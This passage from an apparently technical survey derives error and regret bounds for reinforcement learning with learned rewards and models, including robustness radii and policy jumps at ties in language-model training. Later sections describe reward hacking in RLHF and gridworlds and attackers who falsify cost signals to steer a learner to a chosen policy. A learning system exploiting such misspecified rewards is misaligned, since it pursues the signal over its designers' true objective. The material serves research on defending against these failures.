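$$|V^{\pi}(s)-\hat V^{\pi}(s)|\le\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The reward error is multiplied by the effective horizon, and the model error by the square of that horizon. A wrong reward changes the return by at most $\epsilon_R$ at the step where it occurs. A wrong transition puts the system in the wrong state, where it may lose up to 1 in reward at every later step, and a new wrong transition can happen at each step. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 moves the value by at most 1, while a model that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability can, by the formula, move it by up to 99. *A Survey on Model-Based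 Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this squared growth as the reason some algorithms simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model.

When a task gives only one reward, at the end, the error bound grows at most linearly with the horizon. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) studies tasks where this reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state after $H$ steps. If the model's next-state distribution is within $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ of the true one in total variation at every step, and the average error in scoring the simulated final states is at most $\epsilon_{\text{eval}}$, then the predicted value is off by at most $\epsilon_{\text{eval}}+\min\{1,H\epsilon_{\text{sim}}\}$.

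The lemma comes from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). Their algorithm explores an unknown system and treats a state as "known" once it has tried every action there enough times, a number they derived using the lemma. Their version limits the error in each transition probability rather than the sum of the errors, so the accuracy it requires depends on the number of states. The number of visits sufficient for a state to become known grows with the fourth power of the number of states. Later researchers limited the sum instead, which removes the number of states from the formula. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the lemma to controllers that use the whole history of a run, not just its current state.

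### Why regret is at most twice the value error

Write $B$ for the bound on the value error of any fixed controller, $\pi^*$ for the truly optimal controller and $\hat\pi$ for the controller that is optimal for the learned reward and model. Adding and subtracting the predicted values of both gives

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}=\big[V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\pi^*}\big]+\big[\hat V^{\pi^*}-\hat V^{\hat\pi}\big]+\big[\hat V^{\hat\pi}-V^{\hat\pi}\big]$$

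The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest predicted value. Each outer bracket is the difference between the true and predicted value of one controller, so it is at most $B$. The regret is therefore at most $2B$. The factor of two covers the case where the predicted value is $B$ too low for the best controller and $B$ too high for the chosen one.

If the search for $\hat\pi$ stops early, at a predicted value $\eta$ below the highest, the bound becomes $2B+\eta$. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) applies the same three brackets to a restricted set of controllers, which works as long as the comparison is with the best controller in that set.

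For the robot with a reward error of at most 0.05, the bound is $2\times0.05\times10=1.0$, but the largest possible loss is 0.2. Route A has a true reward of 0.80, so its learned reward is at least 0.75, while route C's learned reward is at most 0.05. The robot will therefore never take C, and taking B loses 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in total.

The formula gives a larger loss because it contains only $\epsilon$ and $\gamma$ and has to hold for every possible set of routes. If B's true reward were 0.70, for example, errors of 0.05 could give A and B the same learned reward of 0.75. A robot that then chose B would lose 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of exactly 1.0.

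On the robot's real routes, the worst-case regret rises in steps, while the bound, $20\epsilon$, rises in a straight line. Below an error of 0.01, the robot always takes A and loses nothing. From 0.01 it may take B and lose 0.2, and from 0.40 it may take C and lose 8. The bound equals 0.2 at an error of 0.01 and 8 at an error of 0.40, so it is exact where the regret jumps and too high in between. A designer who knows the gaps between routes can improve on the bound by checking whether the error could change the chosen action.

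### A tight version of the simulation lemma

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the standard proof counts some misplaced probability more than once. If $\epsilon_T=0.02$, the model misplaces at most 1 per cent of the probability per step. In the standard proof, the bound on the total misplaced probability grows by 1 percentage point at each step. It reaches 100 per cent after 100 steps and 200 per cent after 200, although no more than 100 per cent can be misplaced.

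Lobel and Parr track what the two distributions still have in common. The overlap of two distributions $p$ and $\hat p$ is the sum of the smaller of the two probabilities for each state, and

$$\sum_i\min(p_i,\hat p_i)=1-\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|$$

At least a fraction $1-\epsilon_T/2$ of the overlap between the true and predicted distributions at step $t$ remains at step $t+1$. Both distributions start from the same state, so their overlap after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. In the example, this lower bound is 37 per cent after 100 steps and 13 per cent after 200, and it never becomes negative.

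On the overlapping part, the true and learned rewards differ by at most $\epsilon_R$. On the rest, the worst case is a true reward of 1 and a predicted reward of 0. The gap at step $t$ is therefore at most $1-(1-\epsilon_R)(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$, and the discounted sum of these gaps is

$$|V^{\pi}(s)-\hat V^{\pi}(s)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

A system with two states attains this bound. The true system never leaves the state it starts in, and the reward per step is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The learned reward for the first state is $1-\epsilon_R$, and the learned model moves from the first state to the second with probability $\epsilon_T/2$ per step. The true value of the first state is $1/(1-\gamma)$ and its predicted value is the second fraction in the bound, so the gap equals the bound. The chance of leaving the first state has the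 same effect as a lower discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a 1 per cent chance of leaving per step, the model in effect discounts by 0.98, and the predicted value is about 50 when the true value is 100.

The table gives both bounds for a reward error of 0.01 and a transition error of 0.02.

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Tight bound | Regret bound (twice the tight bound) |
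|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 100.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 910 | 1,820 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the simulation lemma and the tight bound nearly agree, because the lemma is the linear approximation to the tight bound for small errors. At 0.99, the lemma's bound equals the largest possible value, so it rules out nothing, while the tight bound still rules out about half the range.

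In the last column, the doubled bound at 0.99 is 100.5, slightly above the largest possible loss of 100, so it does not limit regret. Doubling a tight bound on value error therefore does not give a tight bound on regret, and Lobel and Parr claim tightness only for the value error. Over a long horizon, a useful regret guarantee requires a smaller model error or more information about the problem than two error bounds.

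For a task that ends after $H$ steps without discounting, the simulation lemma becomes $\epsilon_R H+\epsilon_T H(H-1)/4$, and Lobel and Parr's version becomes

$$H-(1-\epsilon_R)\,\frac{2}{\epsilon_T}\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac{\epsilon_T}{2}\big)^H\Big)$$

With the same errors and 100 steps, these come to 50.5 and 37.2 out of a possible 100.

### Using the spread of the predicted values

Both bounds allow for a wrong transition that takes the system from the best possible state to the worst. In many systems no single step matters that much, since a robot that turns into the wrong aisle can turn back. Repeating the Bellman equation along a real run gives an exact formula that reflects this:

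$$V^{\pi}(s)-\hat V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(R-\hat R+\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}\hat V^{\pi}-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\hat V^{\pi}\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The expectation is over real runs of $\pi$, and the terms inside the sum refer to the state and action at step $t$. Jamieson's lecture notes for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning give a version for model error alone, with the expectation over runs in the learned model and the true values inside the sum. The version above is more practical for a certificate because the designer can compute $\hat V^{\pi}$.

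If the predicted values differ by at most $D$ between any two states, one wrong transition costs at most $\gamma D\epsilon_T/2$, and the value error is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R+\gamma D\,\epsilon_T/2}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the same errors as in the table and $D=2$, this comes to about 3 instead of 50. If $D$ is the spread of values for $\hat\pi$, the controller that is optimal for the learned problem, the regret is at most twice this amount, or about 6 out of 100. This holds because the truly optimal controller's actions cannot have a higher predicted value than those of $\hat\pi$, so replacing its predicted values with those of $\hat\pi$ leaves the inequality valid. $D$ must be the spread over every state that either the real system or the model can reach, and a spread measured on a sample of states may be too small.

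When the objective is the average reward per step, without discounting, the time needed to get from one state to another replaces the horizon in the bound. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Ortner, Gajane and Auer, 2019) bounds how much the best average reward can change when a system's rewards and transition probabilities change over time. If a suitable controller can get from any state to any other in at most $D'$ steps on average, the best average rewards of two systems with reward difference $\epsilon_R$ and transition difference $\epsilon_T$ differ by at most $\epsilon_R+D'\epsilon_T$. For $D'=5$ and the errors in the table, this bound is 0.11 per step.

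Transition error can also exaggerate the harm because it includes differences that don't affect reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static predicts the next image badly but assigns the correct value to every controller. This error contributes zero to the exact formula because $\hat V^{\pi}$ does not depend on the static.

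The problem is worse when states are continuous and transitions are deterministic. A prediction that is wrong by a millimetre puts all the probability on a state that does not occur, so $\epsilon_T$ takes its largest value, 2. Dann and colleagues handle this with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For deterministic transitions, this is the distance between the predicted and actual next states. If the predicted value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and every prediction is within $w$ of the actual next state, the value error is at most $\gamma Lw/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, $L=5$ per metre and $w$ equal to one millimetre, the bound is 0.045. In linear systems with a quadratic cost, the loss shrinks faster, with the square of the error.

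### Average error and density ratios

All the bounds so far depend on the largest error over every state and action, but training usually controls only the average error on the data. Luo and colleagues call this a limitation of the simulation lemma, because a small worst-case error is hard to achieve and to check.

In the earlier robot example, the learned rewards are correct except that C gets 1.0 instead of 0. If C makes up only 0.1 per cent of the training data, and A and B share the rest equally, the average error on the data is 0.001. Putting this average into the worst-case formula would give a regret bound of $2\times0.001\times10=0.02$, but the robot still takes C and loses 8.

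Weighting the error by the controller's occupancy corrects for this. Let $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ be that occupancy and $\mu(s,a)$ the share of the data on each state and action. For reward error alone, the exact formula gives

$$|V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s,a)\,|R-\hat R|=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,\mu(s,a)\,|R-\hat R|$$

If the density ratio $d^{\pi}/\mu$ never exceeds $\kappa$, the value error is at most $\kappa\bar\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the average error on the data.

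For a robot that always takes C, the density ratio is $1/0.001=1000$, and the bound on the value error is $1000\times0.001\times10=10$. The regret bound adds the corresponding term for the optimal controller, which takes route A. Route A makes up about half the data, so its ratio is about 2 and its term is 0.02. The total regret bound is therefore about 10. It is valid, since the robot loses 8, but vacuous, because no route is worth more than 10.

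A better proof would not help the robot, because its predicted value for C is 10 and the true value is 0, so the actual value error is 10. The remedy is more data from C, or a limit on how far the controller may depart from the data. If C made up 10 per cent of the data and the average error were still 0.001, the reward for C could be wrong by at most 0.01. The density ratio would be 10, and the bound on the value error of taking C would fall to 0.1.

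The density ratio is hard to keep small in larger problems, because a bound that covers every possible controller has to use the smallest share of data on any state-action pair. With 10,000 pairs, even uniform data can give a ratio of 10,000. An average reward error of 0.001 then gives a bound of 100 when the largest possible value is 10. If a reachable state has no data, the ratio is infinite.

Model error makes the requirement stricter. Dann and colleagues prove a bound on the loss for rewards between 0 and 1. With occupancy written as a share of time, the bound is $\gamma\kappa\bar\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$, where $\kappa$ is the coverage constant (a density ratio) and $\bar\epsilon_T$ is the average transition error on the data. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an average error of 0.02, a $\kappa$ above about 11 makes the bound vacuous. They call the coverage constant "the critical bottleneck"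 and say the guarantee is void when the data miss states that an exploiting controller would visit.

They also suggest a way to look for such states. They prove that no controller's value error exceeds a constant times the highest total reward a controller can collect when its reward at each step is the model's prediction error. A designer can train a second controller to seek out model errors, then collect more data where it goes. This works well as a search, but an ordinary training run does not certify anything, because it may miss the controller with the highest total and so underestimate that total. The second controller also has to act in the real system, where seeking out model errors may be unsafe.

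Another approach avoids density ratios by limiting how much the controller's action probabilities differ from those of the controller that collected the data. Luo and colleagues give such a bound with one term for the average model error on the data and a second term for the difference between the controllers. For rewards between 0 and 1, the second term is

$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

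where $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest KL divergence between the two controllers' action probabilities in any state. For this term to stay below 1 when $\gamma=0.9$, the divergence must be below about 0.0000125. A controller that collected data by choosing between two actions with equal probability could then shift to 50.25 per cent, but not much further. The formula explains why staying close to the data helps, yet as a numerical certificate it leaves almost no room for improvement.

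### Rewards in states that only the model produces

A flawed model can predict states that never occur in the real system. No data exist on the rewards of these states, and the true reward function may not be defined for them. Talvitie (2018) showed in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* that the rewards assigned to such states can determine whether a controller works at all.

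His example is Shooter, a video game in which a ship fires bullets at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit on the bullseye earns 20. The learned model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a small patch of pixels around it. When the patch is too small to include a bullet just below the target, the model predicts a garbled explosion that never appears in the real game. A reward function that checks for real explosions is correct on every real screen but gives no points for the garbled one, so in simulation firing appears only to lose points.

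The usual bounds assume the worst in this case. They add the reward error on real states to the largest possible reward times the probability that the model reaches a wrong state. The resulting bound is valid, but it includes all of the second term even if the learned reward for the garbled explosion happens to be 20, the correct value.

Talvitie's bound compares rewards directly. It runs the real system and the model in parallel with the same actions, so that at step $t$ the system is in a state $s$ and the model in a state $z$, which may not exist. The error in the predicted value over $T$ steps is then, on average over starting states and actions, at most

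$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|R(s,a)-\hat R(z,a)|\,\big]$$

Talvitie calls this the hallucinated reward error. It has no separate term for model error, so it can be zero even if the model predicts the wrong states throughout, as long as the rewards are right. He proves that it never exceeds the bound that adds reward error to the model's error on its own predicted states.

The proof requires deterministic dynamics and a "blind" simulated controller, whose actions do not depend on the state. Many planning methods meet the second condition by choosing actions at random during simulation. The planner in Talvitie's analysis simulates random actions after each possible first action and picks the first action with the best average result. Its regret bound multiplies the value error by $4/(1-\gamma)$ instead of 2 and adds a term for the limits of such simple planning. That term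 can be large no matter how accurate the model is.

Talvitie compared three reward functions: the "perfect" one that checks for real explosions, one learned from real screens, and one learned by pairing the model's own predicted screens with the rewards from the real game. With the small patch of pixels, the perfect reward function failed, and the one learned from real screens did poorly. When the model had also trained on its own predicted screens, planning with the third reward function worked almost as well as planning with a perfect model. These results are averages over 50 trials in one small game, so they do not show how often the problem arises elsewhere.

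To use the hallucinated bound in a certificate, the designer has to measure the learned reward's error on states that the model generates, not just on real states. The designer has to pair each generated state with what really happened after the same actions, and repeat the measurement whenever the model changes.

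## Checking whether the chosen actions stay the same

A low regret bound does not guarantee which actions the controller will take. A robot that takes route B instead of route A loses only 0.2 out of a value of 8, but it spends all its time in a different corridor. If engineers tested the robot on route A, or kept people out of route A's corridor, those tests and precautions do not cover route B. Anyone who relies on a particular behaviour needs a guarantee about the actions themselves.

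### How far the Q-values can move

Let the dynamics be known, and let the learned reward $\hat R$ differ from the true reward $R$ by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere. Write $Q^*$ and $\hat Q^*$ for the optimal Q-values under the two rewards. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

$$Q^*(s,a)-\hat Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')-\max_{a'}\hat Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

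Let $e$ be the largest difference between the two sets of Q-values. The maxima of two lists cannot differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries, so the last term is at most $\gamma e$. Therefore $e\le\epsilon+\gamma e$, and

$$|Q^*(s,a)-\hat Q^*(s,a)|\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

This inequality looks like the earlier bound on the value of a fixed controller, but each side now uses its own optimal controller, and the two controllers may take different actions. It is a standard result in dynamic programming, and *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses it to analyse jumps in behaviour.

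The same steps also work when the model is wrong. For rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal Q-values then change by at most $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)+\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$, as in the simulation lemma.

### The action-gap test

A reward error can lower the Q-value of the best action by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and raise that of the second-best by the same amount. The best action therefore stays the best if the action gap is larger than

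$$\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The robustness radius from this test is the smallest action gap in any state, multiplied by $(1-\gamma)/2$. The designer can compute this radius from the learned Q-values, without knowing the true ones. If it is greater than $\epsilon$, every reward within $\epsilon$ of the learned one has the same best action in each state, and that includes the true reward if the error bound is correct.

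For the robot that chooses a route once, the Q-values of A and B are 8 and 7.8. The gap is 0.2, so the radius is $0.2\times0.1/2=0.01$. This radius is exact, because 0.01 is also the smallest error at which the robot may take B.

The test tolerates less model error than reward error. With correct rewards and the same gap of 0.2, the model can misplace only about 0.11 per cent of the probability per step under the test.

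Even when the test fails, it can still rule out some actions. The controller will never choose an action whose Q-value is more than $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the best. With a reward error of 0.05, this threshold is 1.0, so the robot might take B but will not take C, whose Q-value is 8 below the best. If engineers have checked both A and B, this guarantee may be enough.

### Why the test is usually too strict

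Suppose the robot can choose its route again at every step. The value of always taking A is still 8. Taking B now lowers the reward for only one step, since the robot can return to A afterwards, so the Q-value of B is $0.78+0.9\times8=7.98$. The gap shrinks to 0.02, and the test gives a radius of 0.001. But the robot keeps choosing A as long as A has the highest learned reward, which is certain for any error below 0.01. The test is therefore too strict by a factor of 10, which is the effective horizon.

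The factor arises because the test allows for an error that lowers every reward after A and raises every reward after B. But after the first step, both futures follow route A, and no error can make the same reward both too low and too high. Most control problems are more like this version than the permanent choice. A controller that acts a hundred times a second has tiny action gaps, because changing one action hardly matters if the next one can correct it.

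### All the rewards that keep a controller optimal

A sharper test starts from the controller. A controller $\pi$ is optimal for a reward $R$ if and only if no change to a single action improves it, which means that for every state and action

$$V^{\pi}(s)\ge R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

For a fixed controller and known dynamics, $V^\pi$ is a weighted sum of rewards, so each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the rewards. Together they define the set of all rewards for which $\pi$ is optimal.

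Rescaling a reward or applying potential-based shaping to it never changes the chosen actions. The earlier estimates of 5.80, 5.78 and 5.00 therefore all lead to the same actions, although the action-gap test certifies only errors below 0.01.

The inequalities also give an exact radius. Let $m(s,a)$ be the left side minus the right, the margin by which $\pi$ beats action $a$. Every reward enters this margin with some weight $g$. The weight is the expected discounted number of visits to that state and action when the system follows $\pi$ from $s$, minus the same number when it takes $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. Errors of at most $\epsilon$ can lower the margin by $\epsilon\sum|g|$ and no more, so the radius is

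$$\min_{s,\;a\ne\pi(s)}\;\frac{m(s,a)}{\sum|g|}$$

For the robot that chooses once, comparing A with B gives weights of 10 and $-10$, so the radius is $0.2/20=0.01$. For the robot that chooses at every step, the later visits to A cancel, which leaves weights of 1 and $-1$ and a radius of $0.02/2=0.01$. The weights' absolute values sum to at most $2/(1-\gamma)$, and the action-gap test in effect uses this maximum everywhere.

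Other error sets fit into the same calculation. Suppose the reward is $\theta^\top\phi$ and regression has placed the weights $\theta$ in the ellipsoid described earlier, with centre $\hat\theta$, matrix $V$ and size $\beta$. Let $G$ be the sum of the features $\phi$, each multiplied by its weight $g$. The controller is optimal for every reward in the ellipsoid if, for every state and alternative action,

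$$\hat\theta^\top G>\beta\sqrt{G^\top V^{-1}G}$$

This test ignores errors that the data have already ruled out. A designer who is unsure about the general level of rewards but has good data on the difference between A and B can therefore certify A.

The exact calculation requires the designer to know the transition probabilities. Its inequalities are linear in the rewards but not in those probabilities, so an uncertain model makes the calculation much harder. Each state-action pair has its own inequality, and checking only a sample of them does not guarantee that the others hold.

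### What happens at a tie

All of these radii shrink to zero as the gap between two actions closes. Xu examines what happens near that point. If every state has a single best action under the current reward and every reward sufficiently close to it, then the optimal action in each state changes continuously with the reward. When the controller chooses from a finite list of actions, continuity means that sufficiently small errors in the reward leave the optimal actions unchanged.

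When actions are continuous, small errors can shift the chosen action slightly instead of leaving it unchanged. In the undiscounted linear system, the true Q-value of a push $u$ is $2.618\,(u-u^*)^2$ worse than that of the best push $u^*$. If every estimated Q-value is wrong by at most $e$, the chosen push is at most $2e$ worse than $u^*$, so it lies within about $\sqrt{0.76\,e}$ of $u^*$. An error of at most 0.01 therefore moves the push by at most 0.09.

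Many controllers cannot satisfy the condition in every state. Suppose a robot can pass a pillar on the left or on the right. Its Q-values change continuously with its position, so the two actions have equal Q-values somewhere between the positions where left is best and those where right is best. The radius over all positions is then zero, however good the learned reward is. A useful certificate has to leave out a band of positions around the tie and specify how often the robot enters it.

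At a tie, Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can force a jump. Suppose actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equally good in state $s_0$ and the controller takes $a_1$. The proof adds a small amount $\eta$ to the Q-value of $a_2$ in $s_0$, lets this addition fade out over nearby states and actions, and leaves the other tied actions as they were. Call the result $Q_\eta$. The Bellman equation, run backwards, then supplies a reward that has exactly these optimal Q-values:

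$$R_\eta(s,a)=Q_\eta(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q_\eta(s',a')\big]$$

The new reward differs from the old one by at most $(1+\gamma)\eta$, and $a_2$ is now the only best action in $s_0$, so the controller has to switch no matter how small $\eta$ is. Randomising over the tied actions does not prevent this. A controller that picks uniformly among ten tied actions goes from 10 per cent each to 100 per cent for one of them, a total variation distance of 0.9.

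The jump barely reduces value under the reward that produced it, since the two actions were equally good just before. It does harm when that reward leaves out something on which the two actions differ. Xu proves that if the true reward is the training reward plus a missing part, the controller is not optimal for the true reward when, in a state it reaches, another action is equally good under the training reward and better under the missing part. For example, suppose A and B both have a training reward of 0.80, but A passes through a crowded corridor, which should have carried a penalty of 0.30 per step. A robot that chooses A loses 3 units of value.

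### How far this explains language models

Xu is mainly interested in language models trained by reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward comes from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. Xu uses ties to explain several known failures. Rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it no incentive to follow formatting instructions or to give reasoning that really leads to its answer. The same theory would explain why a small length penalty can suddenly make a model terse.

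The theorems cover this setting because a finite vocabulary and a length limit automatically satisfy the continuity conditions. The link from the theorems to the failures is an interpretation, and parts of it are weaker than others. The theorems describe exactly optimal controllers, which training a large model does not produce. They also require exact ties. A checker that gives 1 to every correct answer produces many ties, but a learned preference model outputs a real number and will rarely score two answers identically.

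The answer-length example fits the formal model poorly. Xu treats long and short correct answers as tied before the penalty, but the theory uses a discount factor below 1. If the reward arrives at the end of the answer, discounting already makes the shorter answer strictly better.

Xu notes that most such training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. With that penalty, the best controller is unique and changes continuously with the reward, though it may change sharply when the penalty is weak. Xu proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for random behaviour, also removes the jumps.

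For models trained on several rewards at once, Xu assumes that the model behaves as if it optimised a weighted average whose weights depend on the text. If the weights are fixed and each reward is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the average is also wrong by at most $\epsilon$, so the same Q-value bound still applies. Whether trained models form such an average is an empirical question. Xu supports the account with published cases and experiments that perturb the rewards. A sudden change in behaviour is consistent with a tie, but showing that a tie caused it would require measuring how close the competing answers were beforehand.

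### When someone falsifies the signal

Errors can also be deliberate. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, study an attacker who replaces the costs a learner receives. For instance, if a drone's cost depends on its distance from a destination, an attacker can change the cost by sending the drone false GPS coordinates.

Huang and Zhu analyse a learner that uses Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from experience. After each step, the learner moves its estimate for that state and action part of the way towards the observed cost plus the discounted lowest Q-value of the next state. They concentrate on "stealthy" attacks, in which the attacker always reports the same false cost for the same state and action, so that the signal looks consistent. They prove that if the false costs are bounded and the learning steps shrink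 at a suitable rate, Q-learning still converges, but to the optimal Q-values for the false costs. The attacked learner becomes an ordinary controller with a wrong reward, so the bound on Q-values applies to it, with $\epsilon$ as the attacker's largest change to the cost.

The attacker usually wants one particular controller, not just any change. Huang and Zhu derive a "robust region" around the true costs within which no falsification can produce the attacker's target. The Q-value bound gives the size of such a region. To make the target's action the best one in some state, the attacker has to close the difference between its Q-value and the highest one (in terms of reward). Half of this can come from making the best action look worse and half from making the target look better. The attack therefore fails if $\epsilon$ is below

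$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\big[\max_a Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\big]$$

where $\pi^\dagger$ is the target controller. The outer maximum appears because the attacker has to succeed in every state. For the robot that chooses once, the limit is 0.01 if the attacker wants route B and 0.40 if the attacker wants route C. A system with a tiny action-gap radius may therefore still be well protected against the outcomes that would do real damage.

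Outside the region, an attack may or may not work. Huang and Zhu show that the learner adopts the attacker's target policy once the false costs satisfy a set of inequalities. The optimality inequalities above are one such set when they are made strict and $\pi$ is the target, so an attacker can choose false costs using the same inequalities that a designer uses to check that an error is safe. Writing them down requires the transition probabilities. Huang and Zhu define four kinds of attacker by what they know, and only the "omniscient" one knows these probabilities from the start.

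Huang and Zhu also give conditions under which an attacker can produce any controller by falsifying costs in only some of the states. Protecting most of the sensors may therefore not be enough. An attacker who can change only the robot's readings for route B has to raise them by more than 0.02 instead of 0.01, which is not much harder. Huang and Zhu apply their analysis to the control of a water reservoir to illustrate the danger to infrastructure.

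Huang and Zhu's later chapter, *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds a result for temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a fixed controller. The error that an attack adds to this estimate is at most a constant times the size of the attack.

A defender who has received only false costs cannot compute a region centred on the true costs. But if the defender knows a limit on how much the attacker could have changed the costs, the defender can apply the action-gap test to the costs received. Without such a limit, the mirror-world argument of Everitt and colleagues applies and no test can help.

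### A radius for each training update

When a language model is trained on human preferences, an error can reverse a different decision, whether to make an answer more or less likely. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers and a reward model scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error that flips the sign changes the answer's probability in the wrong direction.

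Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define a "certified sign-preservation radius" for each answer. It is the largest distance that the reward model's parameters $\theta$ can move, in any direction, without changing the sign of the advantage $A_j$:

$$\Delta_j=\sup\big\{\tau\ge0:\ \mathrm{sign}\,A_j(\theta')=\mathrm{sign}\,A_j(\theta)\ \text{ for all }\ \|\theta'-\theta\|\le\tau\big\}$$

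For a whole network, even an approximate value requires a separate gradient for every answer, and this exhausted the available memory for fairly small reward models. Ono and colleagues therefore consider errors only in the last layer. That layer computes the score as $w^\top h+b$ from a list of features $h$. Changing $w$ by $\delta$ changes the advantage by $\delta^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list, so the radius is

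$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

This radius is a margin divided by its sensitivity to error, like the exact radius for a controller. If two answers both have an advantage of 0.2, but their features lie at distances 1 and 4 from the average, their radii are 0.2 and 0.05. An answer whose features are farther from the average needs a larger advantage to have the same radius.

During training, Ono and colleagues multiply each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, the two answers get weights of 0.5 and $-1$, so the update for the second answer reverses. This calculation assumes the worst-case error for each answer separately, which is more pessimistic than assuming one wrong reward model for the whole group.

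The experiments used a stronger model in place of the true reward. It labelled the data for a smaller reward model and judged the final answers against human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. TL;DR is a summarisation task, and AlpacaFarm is a benchmark of general instructions. Pythia and Qwen2.5 are families of language models, with sizes given in billions of parameters.

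| Task and model | Standard training | Best of three other robust methods | Weighting by radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The weighting performed best in five of the six settings and added almost no computing time. Some of its leads are small compared with the variation between runs, and several of the results for competing methods come from a single run. Ono and colleagues also tuned every method using the stand-in's judgments, which a designer without access to the true reward could not do.

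The gains were largest when the reward model had little training data. In the Pythia 1B experiments, the reward model's accuracy on the language model's own answers fell towards 50 per cent under standard training but stayed around 60 per cent with the weighting. The method still needed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. When that penalty was very weak, the true reward collapsed with or without the weighting.

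The radius certifies tolerance only to errors in the last layer, for which it is exact. Ono and colleagues prove that it is never smaller than the approximate radius for the whole network, so it can overstate the tolerance to errors elsewhere. It still ranks answers fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between the radius and how often the sign stayed the same under random changes to the whole reward model.

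A larger gap in the guarantee is that nothing measures how far the reward model's parameters are from correct ones. Ono and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to a chosen quantile of the radii in each batch, which fixes the share of updates that the method reverses but doesn't bound the parameter error. They also describe a version that uses the reward model's training data to replace the ball of possible errors with an ellipsoid. Under its approximations, an advantage two standard deviations from zero has about a 2.3 per cent chance of having the wrong sign. That probability is closer to what a certificate needs, although it holds only if the reward model's features can express the true reward.

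### A large radius around a wrong reward

The radius is measured from the learned reward, so even a badly wrong reward can have a large one. The robot that learned 0.80, 0.78 and 1.00 for A, B and C takes route C and loses all 8 units of value. Its Q-value for C is 10 and the next highest is 8, so the action gap is 2 and the radius is 0.10, ten times that of a robot with correct rewards. The certificate is valid, but the true reward is 1.00 away from the learned one, far outside the radius. A radius supports a claim about the true reward only if a separate bound on the learned reward's error is smaller than the radius.

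The same thing can happen in games with deceptive rewards. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trained controllers on grids where trap squares give an observed reward of 4 but count against the true objective, and reaching the goal gives 10 and ends the run. By the end of training, a standard deep Q-learning controller entered traps about 43 times per run on the largest grid.

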